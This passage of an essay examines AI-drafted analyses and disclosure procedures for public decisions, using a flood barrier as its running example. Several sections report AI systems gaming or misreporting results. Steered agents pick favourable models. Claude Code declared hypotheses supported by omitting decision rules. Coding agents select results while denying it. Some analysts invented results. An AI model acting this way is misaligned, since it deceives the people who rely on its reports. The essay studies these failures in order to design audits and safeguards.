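Analysts who studied the same data usually found an effect in the same direction as the original paper, but often it was not statistically significant. Many of these failures concern method. Paper C studied a treatment that applied to whole areas but calculated the uncertainty of the effect from smaller units within them. Correcting this raised the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, from below 0.001 to 0.15.

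Papers A and E deal more directly with structuring choices. In Paper A, 58 percent of the combinations were significant under the published definition of the outcome, but only 2 percent were under an alternative definition. In Paper E, the published effect came entirely from comparisons that used already-treated groups as the baseline. Without those comparisons, the estimate had the opposite sign but was not significant.

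Paper J shows that these percentages can mislead when read alone. Nearly half of its combinations supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

The published texts said little or nothing about many of the choices that mattered most. Five papers made an explicit claim about a particular choice that their own data did not support. One, for example, said that excluding some of the treated groups gave similar results, but excluding them reduced the estimate to about zero. But when authors had identified an important choice and defended it, the assessment often supported them. Gao and Xiao did not draw the ten papers as one random sample, so the table cannot show how often published findings are fragile.

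A model from another developer repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall conclusion on six of the ten papers. On three others, the models disagreed about which significance test to use. On Paper I, the second model never listed a control for trends that already differed between the groups, and 46 percent of its combinations supported the paper, compared with 10 percent of the first model's. The two models gave the same rating to 74 percent of the alternative estimation methods but to only 60 percent of the alternatives for what to measure and on whom. Some choices about what to measure and on whom are much like those about baselines and standing, so a council should be especially wary of relying on one model to list the baseline and standing choices.

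### Analysts who favor an answer

Bertran and colleagues studied how far instructions can steer AI analysts. Four language models tested one hypothesis per dataset on three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI help for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate but left the other choices open. They assigned each analyst one of five personas, ranging from a skeptic to someone told to maximize the evidence for the hypothesis.

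An AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code, and passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67 percent). Even among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extreme personas, depending on the dataset. Telling an analyst that the hypothesis was probably true or false had a modest effect, while instructions to search for support caused the large shifts. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with those instructions, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

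Beliefs alone had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions in the study. On immigration, the gap was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposite views.

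The agents' records show how this happened. In the first round, both sides got nearly identical results. When the early estimates were negative, an agent with anti-immigration views took them as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views blamed differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. Agents with pro-immigration views also more often measured immigration by yearly arrivals, which favored positive results, and less often by the number of resident immigrants. Agents on both sides tended to report a model that suited their beliefs. A gap between the two sides remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship.

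An AI reviewer nevertheless passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86 percent. (Balaji and colleagues mistakenly attribute this figure to Bertran and colleagues.) In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of three human experts passed 78 percent, though the experts often disagreed with one another. Unlike the auditor that passed 67 percent, these reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, so they could judge whether the reported method was sound but not whether the agent had rejected 99 others.

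To detect such selection, Miao and colleagues propose an *m*-value, which compares a reported result with a pool of acceptable analyses of the same data. If $F_-$ is the share of the pool with a result as low or lower, and $F_+$ the share with a result as high or higher, then

$$m = 2\min(F_-, F_+)$$

One human team's strongly negative result on immigration had an *m*-value of 0.03, meaning that about 1.5 percent of the analyses in the pool gave a result that low. Of all the human results, 13.5 percent had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if teams had picked analyses from the pool at random. A town could use the same idea to check whether the verdict in a consultant's draft is unusually favorable. But an unusual draft may be the only one that counts the people downstream, so a low *m*-value is a reason to read the draft closely rather than discard it.

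Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving agents an anti-immigration belief changed their methods on the immigration question but not their average estimates or their conclusions. These agents were newer, and they reported many estimates instead of choosing one, which probably left less room for selection.

When explicitly told to find support for the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90 percent of runs, up from 10 percent, though its estimates hardly changed. It mostly did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and significant. This is another reason to finalize each draft, including its combining rule, before scoring starts.

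### Auditing the reasons for each choice

Bertran and colleagues' auditor gave each analysis one overall verdict. Balaji and colleagues' system, ForkSCOPE, instead records each choice separately. Language models read each analysis's code and report, and link each choice to the lines of code that carry it out and to any stated reason for it. The system then groups choices that answer the same question, and a person settles the doubtful cases.

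The researchers applied the method to 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the red-card data. They found that analysts had answered 317 distinct questions, with 777 alternative answers. Only 17 of the questions came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also really divided them. How analysts calculated uncertainty was most strongly associated with whether they found bias.

About 7 to 9 percent of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, so anyone reading only the reports would miss some choices. That figure is rough, because it about doubled when a different model read the reports.

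Fixed checklists also miss choices. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories of decisions, but a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted fit none of them. Similarly, if someone compared drafts of the barrier question using a form that lists only cost, safety and wildlife, the form would have no place for a criterion about the view of the river.

Auditing each choice separately also lets reviewers keep the sound parts of an analysis that contains a bad step. If a draft has an absurd discount rate but is the only one to mention the people downstream, the town can reject the rate and still take those people into account. ForkSCOPE's display also hides which way each alternative moves the result, so that reviewers judge each one on its merits.

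Two independent runs of the system identified the same 40 questions among those that more than ten analyses had reached. The runs agreed less on rare questions, which is a drawback for finding concerns that only one drafter raises. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system helps people review choices better.

### Sampling analysts or listing choices

Sampling analysts can reveal choices nobody thought to list, but it easily misses unpopular ones. If each analyst or team independently has a 2 percent chance of choosing some alternative, there is a 56 percent chance that none of 29 teams will choose it. With 150 analysts, the chance falls to 5 percent. However, as with drafts, running one model repeatedly cannot reveal choices it never makes.

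A sample also makes it hard to separate choices that go together. Suppose every drafter who counts the people downstream also uses a 40-year horizon, and everyone else uses 20 years. The drafts can't show which choice changed the verdict, but a grid can, because it includes the combinations nobody chose.

Listing the choices covers unpopular alternatives and isolates their effects, but the results depend on who writes the list. For Paper I, one missing item made the paper look much more robust. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. The human finance teams' use of relative changes is a good reason to include people too.

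The two designs work best together, with separate drafts supplying the alternatives for the grid, but screening those alternatives needs care. Gao and Xiao's system keeps an alternative that measures something different from the original claim, but leaves it out when calculating how often the conclusion holds. That is reasonable for testing a published claim, but for the flood barrier it could exclude the result that counts the people downstream, because the original question was about benefits to the town. An AI validator can reject a faulty formula, but it should not decide whose losses belong in the question.

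## Reporting the choices and asking people to approve them

People can decide whose losses belong in an evaluation only if someone shows them there is a decision to make. The disclosure presents this decision in a short table, which goes first to the people who approve the evaluation's structure and later to everyone who reads the verdict.

### What a disclosure contains

Each line covers one structuring choice and gives the option taken, the main alternative, who proposed each, and whether the alternative changes the verdict. In this example for the flood barrier, the draft counts only the town's residents, over a 40-year period and without discounting, and the barrier passes by a margin of 60 million.

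| Choice | Option taken | Main alternative | Result with the alternative | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much later years count | As much as the first year | 3 percent discount rate | −7.5 million: reversal | AI model; alternative from the town treasurer |
| Whose losses count | Town residents | People downstream too | −4 million: reversal | AI model; alternative from a farmer downstream |
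| Harm to wildlife and the view | Left out | Include it | Reversal if the harm exceeds 1.5 million a year | AI model; alternative from a resident |
| How long the barrier lasts | 40 years | 60 years | +140 million: no reversal by itself | Town engineers; alternative from the builder |
| Baseline | Repairs the town has paid for | No repairs | Rejected, because the repairs will happen anyway | Town engineers; alternative from a second AI model |

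The results column changes one choice at a time, so the disclosure also needs a note on combinations. A barrier that lasts 60 years still passes if the people downstream are counted (+44 million) or if the discount rate is 3 percent (+11 million), but it fails if both apply (−34 million). The barrier's life therefore matters more than its own line in the disclosure shows.

Nobody has put a price on the harm to the wildlife or the view, so that line gives a break-even figure instead. The barrier's 60 million surplus, spread over 40 years, is 1.5 million a year, and the council can ask whether the harm is close to that. Nobody has priced the lives the barrier might save either, and those would count in its favor.

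The last column may show, for example, that every option favoring the barrier came from the company that wants to build it. In that case, the council should ask someone else for alternatives. The column also shows which choices an AI model made without anyone asking it to.

### The order of the lines

The choices that can reverse the verdict should come first, because many readers won't study the whole list. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately bad, for improving a proposal they had just written. Of the 65 students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion, 20 accepted all eight, in a median time of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion.

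A disclosure with forty lines would probably work less well. The experiment did not vary the order of the suggestions, so the case for ordering by effect rests on common sense. If a council member reads only two lines, those should be the two that matter most.

Any choice whose effect nobody has computed belongs near the top, since the effect may be large. Any choice that leaves out a group of people also belongs there, whether or not counting them would change the verdict. Most other choices can go in an appendix.

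### Approval before anyone knows the result

Once council members learn that the barrier passes only if the neighbors don't count, they can no longer consider what a town owes its neighbors in general without also deciding about the barrier.

One solution is to make two copies of the disclosure. The published copy looks like the specimen. The copy for approval comes earlier and replaces the results with a count of how often changing each choice reverses the verdict. With the repairs as the baseline, the discount rate, standing and the barrier's life give eight combinations. Changing any one of the three while holding the other two fixed reverses the verdict in two of four cases. A council member who reads "2 of 4" beside each choice learns that all three deserve thought, but not whether the barrier passes under the draft. Whoever computes the eight results for these counts should not be one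 of the approvers.

Approving the structure before seeing results has a drawback, because people often discover what they care about by looking at results. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, noticed this while testing a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a language model's outputs. People needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, which the researchers called "criteria drift". Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance.

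Later work supports this. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derived new criteria by comparing a model's outputs during training, and the rubrics tended to grow. One new criterion penalized answers that list too many things, which few people would think to include in a rubric before a model started padding its answers.

The approvers therefore need a way to reopen a choice. Any of them can ask in writing to change a line, explaining what they have learned since the approval. As with revised drafts, the record keeps both versions, the reason for the change and the verdict under each version. Learning that the marsh is the county's only nesting site is a good reason to reopen the wildlife line, but wanting to keep the barrier from failing is not.

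Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, also treat criteria drift as a reason to keep rubrics open to revision. Their software lets writers edit the rubric after seeing how it scores their text. That works well for someone improving their own essay, but a council also needs the written record because its verdict affects other people.

It can be hard to tell whether a request to reopen reflects a change of mind or a dislike of the result. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) suggests a useful check. People rated AI-generated ideas in two waves, with the same control idea in both. If someone rated the control idea a point higher the second time, the researchers subtracted a point from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI ideas. Without this correction, a system could seem to have improved when only the raters' standards had changed.

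A council could do something similar by having its members weight the same concerns for an unrelated project, such as a bridge. Suppose a member later wants to raise the weight of wildlife by 10 points for the barrier. If they would now make the same change for the bridge, they have probably come to care more about wildlife in general. If not, they have either learned something about this river or want a different verdict, and their written reason should help show which.

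### Merging drafts or showing them side by side

When drafts disagree, a disclosure can present one merged version or show the drafts side by side. OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of the two approaches. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how a chatbot should answer contested questions. For each question, participants ranked four responses and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and they could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the data contained 986 questions and around 15,000 criteria.

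The researchers released the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps every usable criterion, about 15 per prompt, including those that contradict one another. For the core version, a language model merged equivalent criteria and selected up to four compatible ones with high average ratings, and people reviewed the results.

To test both versions, the researchers had 982 people rank three new responses to prompts drawn from a set of 140. They then checked how often each version's scores put two responses in the same order as the crowd's average ranking. The full version matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs and the core version for 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

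Merging therefore doesn't make the scores worse at predicting the crowd's ranking. But an average ranking mostly reflects what the majority wants, so this test could hardly detect the loss of a minority's criteria. When the researchers compared the scores with individual choices, people chose the higher-scoring response only a little over 60 percent of the time.

The three responses in the test were also similar, since two were rewrites of the third. For the four original responses, which a model had written to express different points of view, the figures were only 0.61 and 0.58. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests directly because the responses differed so much. Still, we would expect lower figures if a single score works less well when the responses take sides.

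One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the chatbot should stick to economics and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Another is that it should give Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice, and a third is that it should point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.

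The core version has these four criteria:

- Keep a neutral, culturally sensitive tone.
- Give factual economic advantages, with sources.
- Mention how polygyny affects gender equality.
- Use simple analogies to explain the economics.

The dispute over religion has disappeared, and the criterion about patriarchal power has become a mild request to mention gender equality, but the advice about analogies is still there. Selecting by average rating and compatibility tends to have this effect. Suppose half the participants rate a criterion +8 and half rate it −8, while everyone rates the advice about analogies +3. The disputed criterion averages zero, so the advice about analogies is selected instead.

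Merging drafts for the flood barrier could go wrong in the same way. The merged draft would include "keeps homes dry", "affordable" and "easy to maintain". But "counts losses downstream" and "spends the town's money only on the town" conflict, so it might omit both, leaving out the question the council most needs to settle.

The full version is no better suited to approval. It is long and untidy, and often no response could satisfy all of it. It also keeps criteria that the participants rejected. For example, one criterion for a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women says the chatbot should help as long as the advice is legal, even though that criterion's average rating was negative.

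A reasonable compromise is to present the merged draft with the conflicts directly underneath, showing which criteria the merging removed, what they conflicted with, and how people's ratings divided. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results for contested prompts under different weights or for different groups. Multicriteria mapping goes further and keeps every participant's result separate.

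### The conceptual multiverse

One choice can determine which others arise, but a table presents them as if they were independent. If the council counts the people downstream, it must also decide whether their losses count in full and whether compensation would change that. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that arranges such choices in a tree. Each branching point is a question with several options, and each path through the tree ends in an answer.

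Three AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce the tree. One generates it, another looks for faults and a third repairs them. The checking agent applies six tests, which would work like this for the barrier:

- Each step must have one clear effect. "Treat the neighbors fairly" fails because it could mean counting their losses or compensating them.
- An option must state everything it does. "Count the neighbors" fails if choosing it also changes the horizon to 60 years.
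- The options must differ from one another in substance.
- No option may contradict an earlier choice.
- No reasonable option may be missing. A choice between the town and the whole country leaves out the river basin.
- Each question must follow naturally from the ones before it.

A repair can introduce a new fault. For example, making a vague step more precise may make it do more than its option says. The researchers tuned the system with one expert each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry, and the checks matched the expert's verdict on 91 percent of held-out test cases. That is a good result, although each expert had helped define the standard.

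The test for missing options is probably the weakest of the six, because the same model wrote the tree.

Fifteen students tried the system, five in each field. The philosophy students discussed a question with ChatGPT, wrote a short essay, explored the tree and then revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or a conclusion, one reorganized the essay and one added open questions.

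The alignment students used prompts from CoVal. Each ranked four responses and described how an assistant should answer, then did both again after exploring the tree. One student chose a question about why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries. This student first wanted the assistant to begin with the harm the products do, but later preferred that it give historical and commercial context and ask what the user wanted to know. Another student traced a group of bad answers to one flawed assumption near the top of the tree, which a ranking of finished answers would not have shown.

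The study is good evidence that people find the tree informative, but it does not show that the tree improves their decisions. Everyone used the tree second, so some of the revisions may have come from having more time to think. The researchers relied on the students' own accounts of the changes and had no one grade the essays. With so few participants, they also could not separate the effects of the generated choices, the checks and the interface.

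One student found the tree overwhelming, and another worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure". The trees for alignment averaged 173 decisions and 394 answers, far too many to go through in a council meeting. A tree of that size is more useful to the person preparing the disclosure, who can pick out the few branches that change the verdict.

The interface also lets people start from an answer they like and trace it back to the choices behind it. Ye and colleagues included this because a question can be hard to answer until people see where its options lead. This is useful for exploring a problem, but it is a poor way to approve a structure because it invites people to choose the verdict first.

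### Accepting a finished draft

People are more likely to accept a draft than to write the same one themselves. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with labels rather than criteria. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people labeling each quotation. In the main part of the study, which used conversations about health and vaccines in New York, the majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's proposed labels when they hadn't seen the proposals and 81 to 87 percent when they had.

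All five people chose the model's label 8 percent of the time without help and 38 percent of the time when the screen had already highlighted it. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. With suggestions, people felt more confident but worked no faster.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The majority chose the label "Basing decisions on data" for 4 of the 200 quotations without suggestions and for 19 with them. The task was subjective, so the new labels were not necessarily wrong. But if five council members approve the same AI draft, their approval is worth much less than five independent opinions.

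It would also be a mistake to use the approved draft to measure how well the model writes drafts. GPT-4's accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers compared its labels with those of people who had seen GPT-4's.

Analysts seem to respond to a proposed structure in much the same way. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), people sorting documents into topics produced different topic lists depending on whether they had seen a language model's list. A topic list is closer to a decomposition than a single label is.

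*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, with rubrics written by professionals rather than models. Other experts then read each finished criterion and marked whether they agreed that it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed 93.9 percent of the time.

This figure is only suggestive here because it shows that the criteria were sound, but not that the second expert would have written them or that none was missing. The instructions asked authors to cover every aspect of a perfect response, but the 93.9 percent comes from judging the criteria one at a time. Even at that rate, a typical rubric of 17 criteria contains about one that the second expert would reject.

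Experts can also approve a criterion and then disagree about what it requires. When two experts in the same project applied the criteria to the same answers, their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A disclosure can reduce this problem by including, for each important criterion, an example of an option that passes and one that fails.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, help explain why approving a list differs from writing one. They asked people facing an important decision to list their objectives, then had them pick out the relevant ones from a longer list. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as their own, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The same thing happened in a real strategic decision at a technology company.

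People sometimes accept a suggestion for good reason. A shop owner who reads "access for ambulances" in a draft may realize that it matters a great deal. But someone who accepts every plausible suggestion will also tick that box.

People can also be wrong about whether a list is complete. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) reports a small study of an AI scoring tool called Attune, in which six participants found the AI-written criteria exhaustive and necessary. But two of those six also added new criteria.

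The simplest precaution is to have approvers write down their own concerns before they see the draft. Ten minutes is enough for a first list. Any concern they list that is missing from the draft is a candidate for a new line, and points they accept only after reading the draft deserve a second look. The approval copy should also not mark which option the draft took, because approvers can easily default to a highlighted option.

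Asking for written reasons also helps. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, another group of students, who had to justify each decision, accepted 41 percent of the bad suggestions, compared with 65 percent in the group that gave no reasons, and accepted the good ones about as often. Splitting the list into separate decisions seems to do little on its own. A third group could accept the whole list at once, and 32 percent of them did, almost the same as the 31 percent who accepted all eight suggestions one by one.

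Many of the reasons were thin, however. Students wrote "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", or repeated the benefits that the AI had promised. A council might take more care, since this was a class exercise with little at stake. But to avoid collecting many thin answers, it should probably ask for reasons only on the few lines that can reverse the verdict.

Good prose may also make people less critical. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human ones, mainly because the AI text was easier to read, though authors with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more. If the same holds for disclosures, people will question a fluent AI draft less than they should, so at least one approver should know the subject well.

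Software can make it even easier to accept suggestions. With iRULER, a user can replace their whole rubric with a suggested one in a single click. Bai and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people wrote rubrics, and had an AI judge score the rubrics on how well the criteria fit the task, how distinct the performance levels were and how descriptive the wording was. A rubric can score well on all three without expressing what its user cares about.

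### Who has the authority to approve

Asking people for their views does not give them the power to decide. Hitzig and colleagues state that CoVal's criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI, which sets out its own positions in a separate document. That is honest and probably sensible, since 1,000 volunteers have no mandate to govern a product that many millions of people use. But OpenAI could not claim from this consultation that the public had approved its models' behavior. A disclosure should therefore say whether each group was consulted or gave its approval.

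Giving everyone a vote does not solve this problem either, because someone still has to choose whose views to include. Ye and colleagues describe two earlier systems designed to account for disagreement. In WeBuildAI, each stakeholder builds a model of what they want and the models vote on their behalf, but someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Jury Learning models each person who labels data, and the developer chooses whose judgments a system should follow.

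When people vote on each choice separately, the resulting structure can also lead to a verdict that most of them would reject. Suppose three council members are considering the barrier, and all three agree to use the repairs as the baseline and to assume a life of 40 years.

| | Whose losses count | Discount rate | Net benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Town | None | +60 million | Build |
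| Member B | Town and downstream | None | −4 million | Reject |
| Member C | Town | 3% | −7.5 million | Reject |
| Majority on each choice | Town | None | +60 million | Build |

Two of the three members would count only the town, and two of the three would not discount. Under those majority choices, the barrier passes by 60 million, although two members reject it on their own assumptions. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The council can detect it by having each member submit a complete set of choices before anyone sees a result, then publishing the verdict for each set beside the verdict from the majority choices.

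Voting rules don't determine which choices a council has the right to make. The town can decide for itself how much to spend on the view. But it has no right to decide whether to count the people downstream, and the council has an interest in leaving them out, so an authority responsible for the whole river should make that choice, if there is one.

Such an authority would not need everyone's agreement, since requiring it would let a single landowner block any barrier. It should hear from both sides, give its reasons and record who objected. An AI system that prepares the disclosure can pass on those objections, but it should not rule on them or treat silence as consent.

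If no such authority exists, the council can still vote on the barrier, but it should not present its choice about whether to count the neighbors as settled. The published verdict would read: "With a 40-year life and no discounting, the barrier passes if only the town counts and fails if the people downstream count too. The council counted only the town, and the downstream residents object."

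## Cost, manipulation and when to use the safeguard

AI models have made drafts and grids quick to produce, but people still have to compare the drafts and approve the structure, which takes as long as before. Faster drafting also makes cheating easier, because anyone can generate a hundred drafts and choose which three to show the council.

### What the published cost figures cover

The best cost estimates come from studies of AI analysts, in which agents wrote and ran code on real datasets. A decomposition is a page or two of text, so it should cost less.

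| Work | Model usage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 150 AI analysts, three rounds each | $1,558 | About 25 hours, twelve agents at a time |
| One AI analyst, first round only (median) | $3.17 | 53 minutes |
| Listing, checking and running the choices in one published paper | $28 to $96, median $56 | 2.0 to 4.9 hours |
| One AI analyst trying 100 statistical models | $1.68 | 15 minutes |
| A pool of several thousand analyses of one question | About $100 | Not given |

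The first three rows come from Gao and Xiao and the last two from Miao and colleagues. The prices exclude the time researchers spent setting up the runs and checking the results.

The 150 agents followed the design of the finance study done by 164 human teams. Bosch-Rosa and Kassner (2023) roughly estimate in *Non-Standard Errors* that the human study took about 27 years of work, allowing two months for each team, whatever its size, and two days for each of 34 reviewers. The human teams studied European futures instead of an American fund and used some methods that no agent tried, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 27 years and the agents' 25 hours.

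For rubrics, Song and colleagues report that having each judge write its own takes 3 to 4 times the tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) of ordinary scoring. The rubric depends only on the task, so software can store it and reuse it for every text that answers the same task, which lowers the figure to about 1.3. If the first text costs 3.5 times as much as ordinary scoring, the average over $n$ texts is

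$$1.3 + \frac{2.2}{n}$$

That is about 1.5 for ten texts and 1.3 for a hundred. A town deciding on a single flood barrier gets little of this saving.

Fu and colleagues use five model calls per question to draft criteria, one for each role. Scoring soon takes more calls than drafting. The five roles can produce up to 35 criteria, so scoring ten responses can take 350 calls at one judge call per criterion for each response.

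### Where people's time goes

Stirling and Coburn allow 10 to 20 minutes each for the introduction, options, criteria, weights and closing of a multicriteria mapping interview, and 60 to 90 minutes for scoring. Drafters in the safeguard don't score anything, because every draft uses the same factual answers, so an interview takes 50 to 100 minutes. The interviewer spends the same amount of time, then has to tidy the notes and may need to have the recording transcribed. A scoping call beforehand adds more time.

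As drafts are added, the work of matching their criteria grows faster than the work of writing them. Two drafts with ten criteria each give 100 possible pairs to compare, five such drafts give 1,000, and twenty give 19,000. Software can discard most of these pairs, but someone has to read the doubtful ones, which often contain a disagreement about values that is easy to miss.

The number of combinations in a grid is the product of the number of options for each choice. Three choices with three options each give 27 combinations, and six such choices give 729. Gao and Xiao paid $553 for 1,755 estimates, or about 32 cents each, so 729 would cost roughly $230. Reading the results is harder, because at a minute each, a council member would need 27 minutes for 27 combinations and about 12 hours for 729.

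Gao and Xiao limited their grids to between 100 and 250 combinations per analysis. A town could compute fewer by starting from one result and changing at most two choices at a time. With six choices of three options each, it would have the starting result, 12 single changes and 60 double changes, or 73 results instead of 729. This would catch every reversal in the barrier example that needed two changes together but miss any that needed three.

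### Making many drafts and showing a few

Suppose that one AI draft in ten favors the barrier. A builder who orders 30 drafts, for roughly $95 in total at the price of Gao and Xiao's first-round analysts, will get about three that favor it. The builder can then truthfully tell the council that three separately written drafts support the barrier.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how convincing such a selection can look. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all happened to show the human pattern and present them as a robustness check.

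The countermeasure is to record the number of drafts, the models and the exact brief before anyone runs the models, and then keep every draft. In Vaccaro's template for registering AI experiments, researchers also report how many versions of the prompt they tried beforehand. For the barrier, the town clerk could register "two models, three drafts each" and run them, so that the builder can't choose among the drafts. Anyone may add a draft later if it is labeled as an addition.

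A rule that only asks people to disclose what they did is much weaker. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that searching with an AI assistant leaves no record for an auditor to check unless someone arranges for one. It also cites a survey of 5.2 million papers in which 70 percent of journals had policies on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1 percent of papers published after 2023 disclosed any. Many of those papers may not have used AI, but surely more than 0.1 percent did.

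The record should also come from the software's logs, not the agent's own account. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), coding agents sometimes select results strongly while claiming that they don't, and their statistical corrections for this selection are not enough. The paper's proposed remedy requires extra runs of the agent to estimate how it selects.

Registration does not prevent rehearsal. Anyone can use a released model, so the builder can try out briefs in private and register the one that gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet, which rules out rehearsal but means waiting. A town that cannot wait could draw the models by lot after the brief is final. The builder could still look for a brief that works on every model that might be drawn,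 but that is harder.

### Choosing drafters for their leanings

A builder who knows how drafters tend to think doesn't need to discard any drafts. The builder can instead choose drafters who are likely to write what the builder wants, such as three retired dam engineers or three AI personas written to value solid infrastructure.

Reviewing each draft for errors is unlikely to expose this. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, reports from agents with opposite beliefs passed the AI review at similar rates. A similar gap between the two sides also remained when the researchers specified in advance exactly what the agents had to estimate.

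The results were also predictable from the analytical choices. On the immigration question, a program given only descriptions of the choices behind one positive and one negative result would correctly tell which was which about 92 percent of the time. Someone who knows which choices a drafter favors can therefore often guess the verdict before commissioning the draft.

Steering doesn't always work so well. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis barely moved the agents' estimates. Those estimates came from data, though, whereas a drafter who sets weights has no data to limit the effect of steering.

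The best protection is to let each side nominate the same number of drafters and to publish who nominated whom. For AI drafters, the clerk can also run the same brief with the opposite persona, much as Bertran and colleagues did, to show the council whether the choice of persona changes the verdict.

Giving each side the same number of drafters protects only the sides that somebody has recognized. If the builder and the taxpayers' association nominate two drafters each, the panel is balanced on whether the town should spend the money, but no drafter represents the people downstream.

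### Writing a brief that fixes the answer

A question such as "Which option best protects the town's residents over the next 60 years?" fixes whose losses count, and over what period, before anyone starts drafting. The drafts will then all agree on both points, and their agreement will look like independent support even though it comes from the question.

Even an honest project has a document like this. Gao and Xiao say the most consequential human input to their system is a short configuration file that states which conclusion the agents will test. A person reviews the file before each run, and every headline result in it must cite an exact place in the published paper.

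The town can do the same by publishing the brief word for word and requiring a law or council resolution to be cited for each restriction in it. Opponents should be able to submit a rival brief, and the same drafters (or fresh runs of the same models) can answer both. If the rival brief is about how to manage floods across the river valley, the drafts may include upstream marshes and downstream farms that the first brief excluded.

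This works only if opponents read the brief in time. It also can't expose an assumption that both briefs share, such as that people will go on living on the floodplain.

### Adding weak alternatives

A builder who wants a 60-year life for the barrier can add alternatives of 30 and 100 years, so that 60 looks like the sensible middle. The same trick works with whole drafts, since a draft that gives wildlife no weight makes one that gives it 3 percent look balanced.

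Consumer research has found that shoppers tend to choose the middle option. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who approve decompositions, but there is little reason to expect councils to behave differently.

Most of the padding disappears when someone has to defend each alternative in public under the grid's admission rules. A screener who did not write the list should check it. In Gao and Xiao's system, the agent that lists the alternatives does not see the validator's ratings until the list is complete.

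Break-even figures also help, because padding the grid with extra alternatives doesn't change them. Compared with the repairs, and counting only the town, the barrier has to last 25 years to repay its cost, whether or not someone has added a 100-year alternative. Adding that alternative would change an average over the grid or a count of favorable results.

Strict screening is also risky because a screener can reject a strong alternative by calling it weak, so the written reasons for each rejection should stay in the record. Some people will also sincerely defend an extreme position, and the council then has to hear it.

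### Letting one AI system do everything

When a single model writes the five drafts, the table of matches and the summary, people downstream whom it leaves out of one will probably be missing from all three. Even if one draft does mention them, the model may drop them when it merges similar criteria.

Fu and colleagues avoided using a model to merge similar criteria, partly because merging is a further judgment that can add its own bias to the final rubric.

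Gao and Xiao's rule is that no agent checks its own work. A step is finished only when another agent or a program has examined its output, and scripts generate every number in the final report. The reviewing agents caught two serious errors before the human reviewers did.

Auditors also need the full record of each run. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recited published findings from memory instead of analyzing the data.

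For the comparison to be a barrier to manipulation, different models should write and match the drafts, and a person should check the summary against the originals. The person can do this quickly by picking the three oddest criteria in the drafts and seeing whether they appear in the summary.

Agents with separate roles can still make the same errors. In Gao and Xiao's main runs, the agents that produced the work and those that checked it were all Claude models. Using models from other developers would have helped only somewhat, since their errors overlap too. Gao and Xiao note that their measure gives no weight to an alternative that no agent proposed.

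### Who chooses the drafters

All these countermeasures require someone to choose the drafters and decide which alternatives to admit, and those are also value judgments. A panel could oversee these decisions, but someone would have to choose the panel. A critic can therefore fairly say that the safeguard moves the value judgment up one level without removing it.

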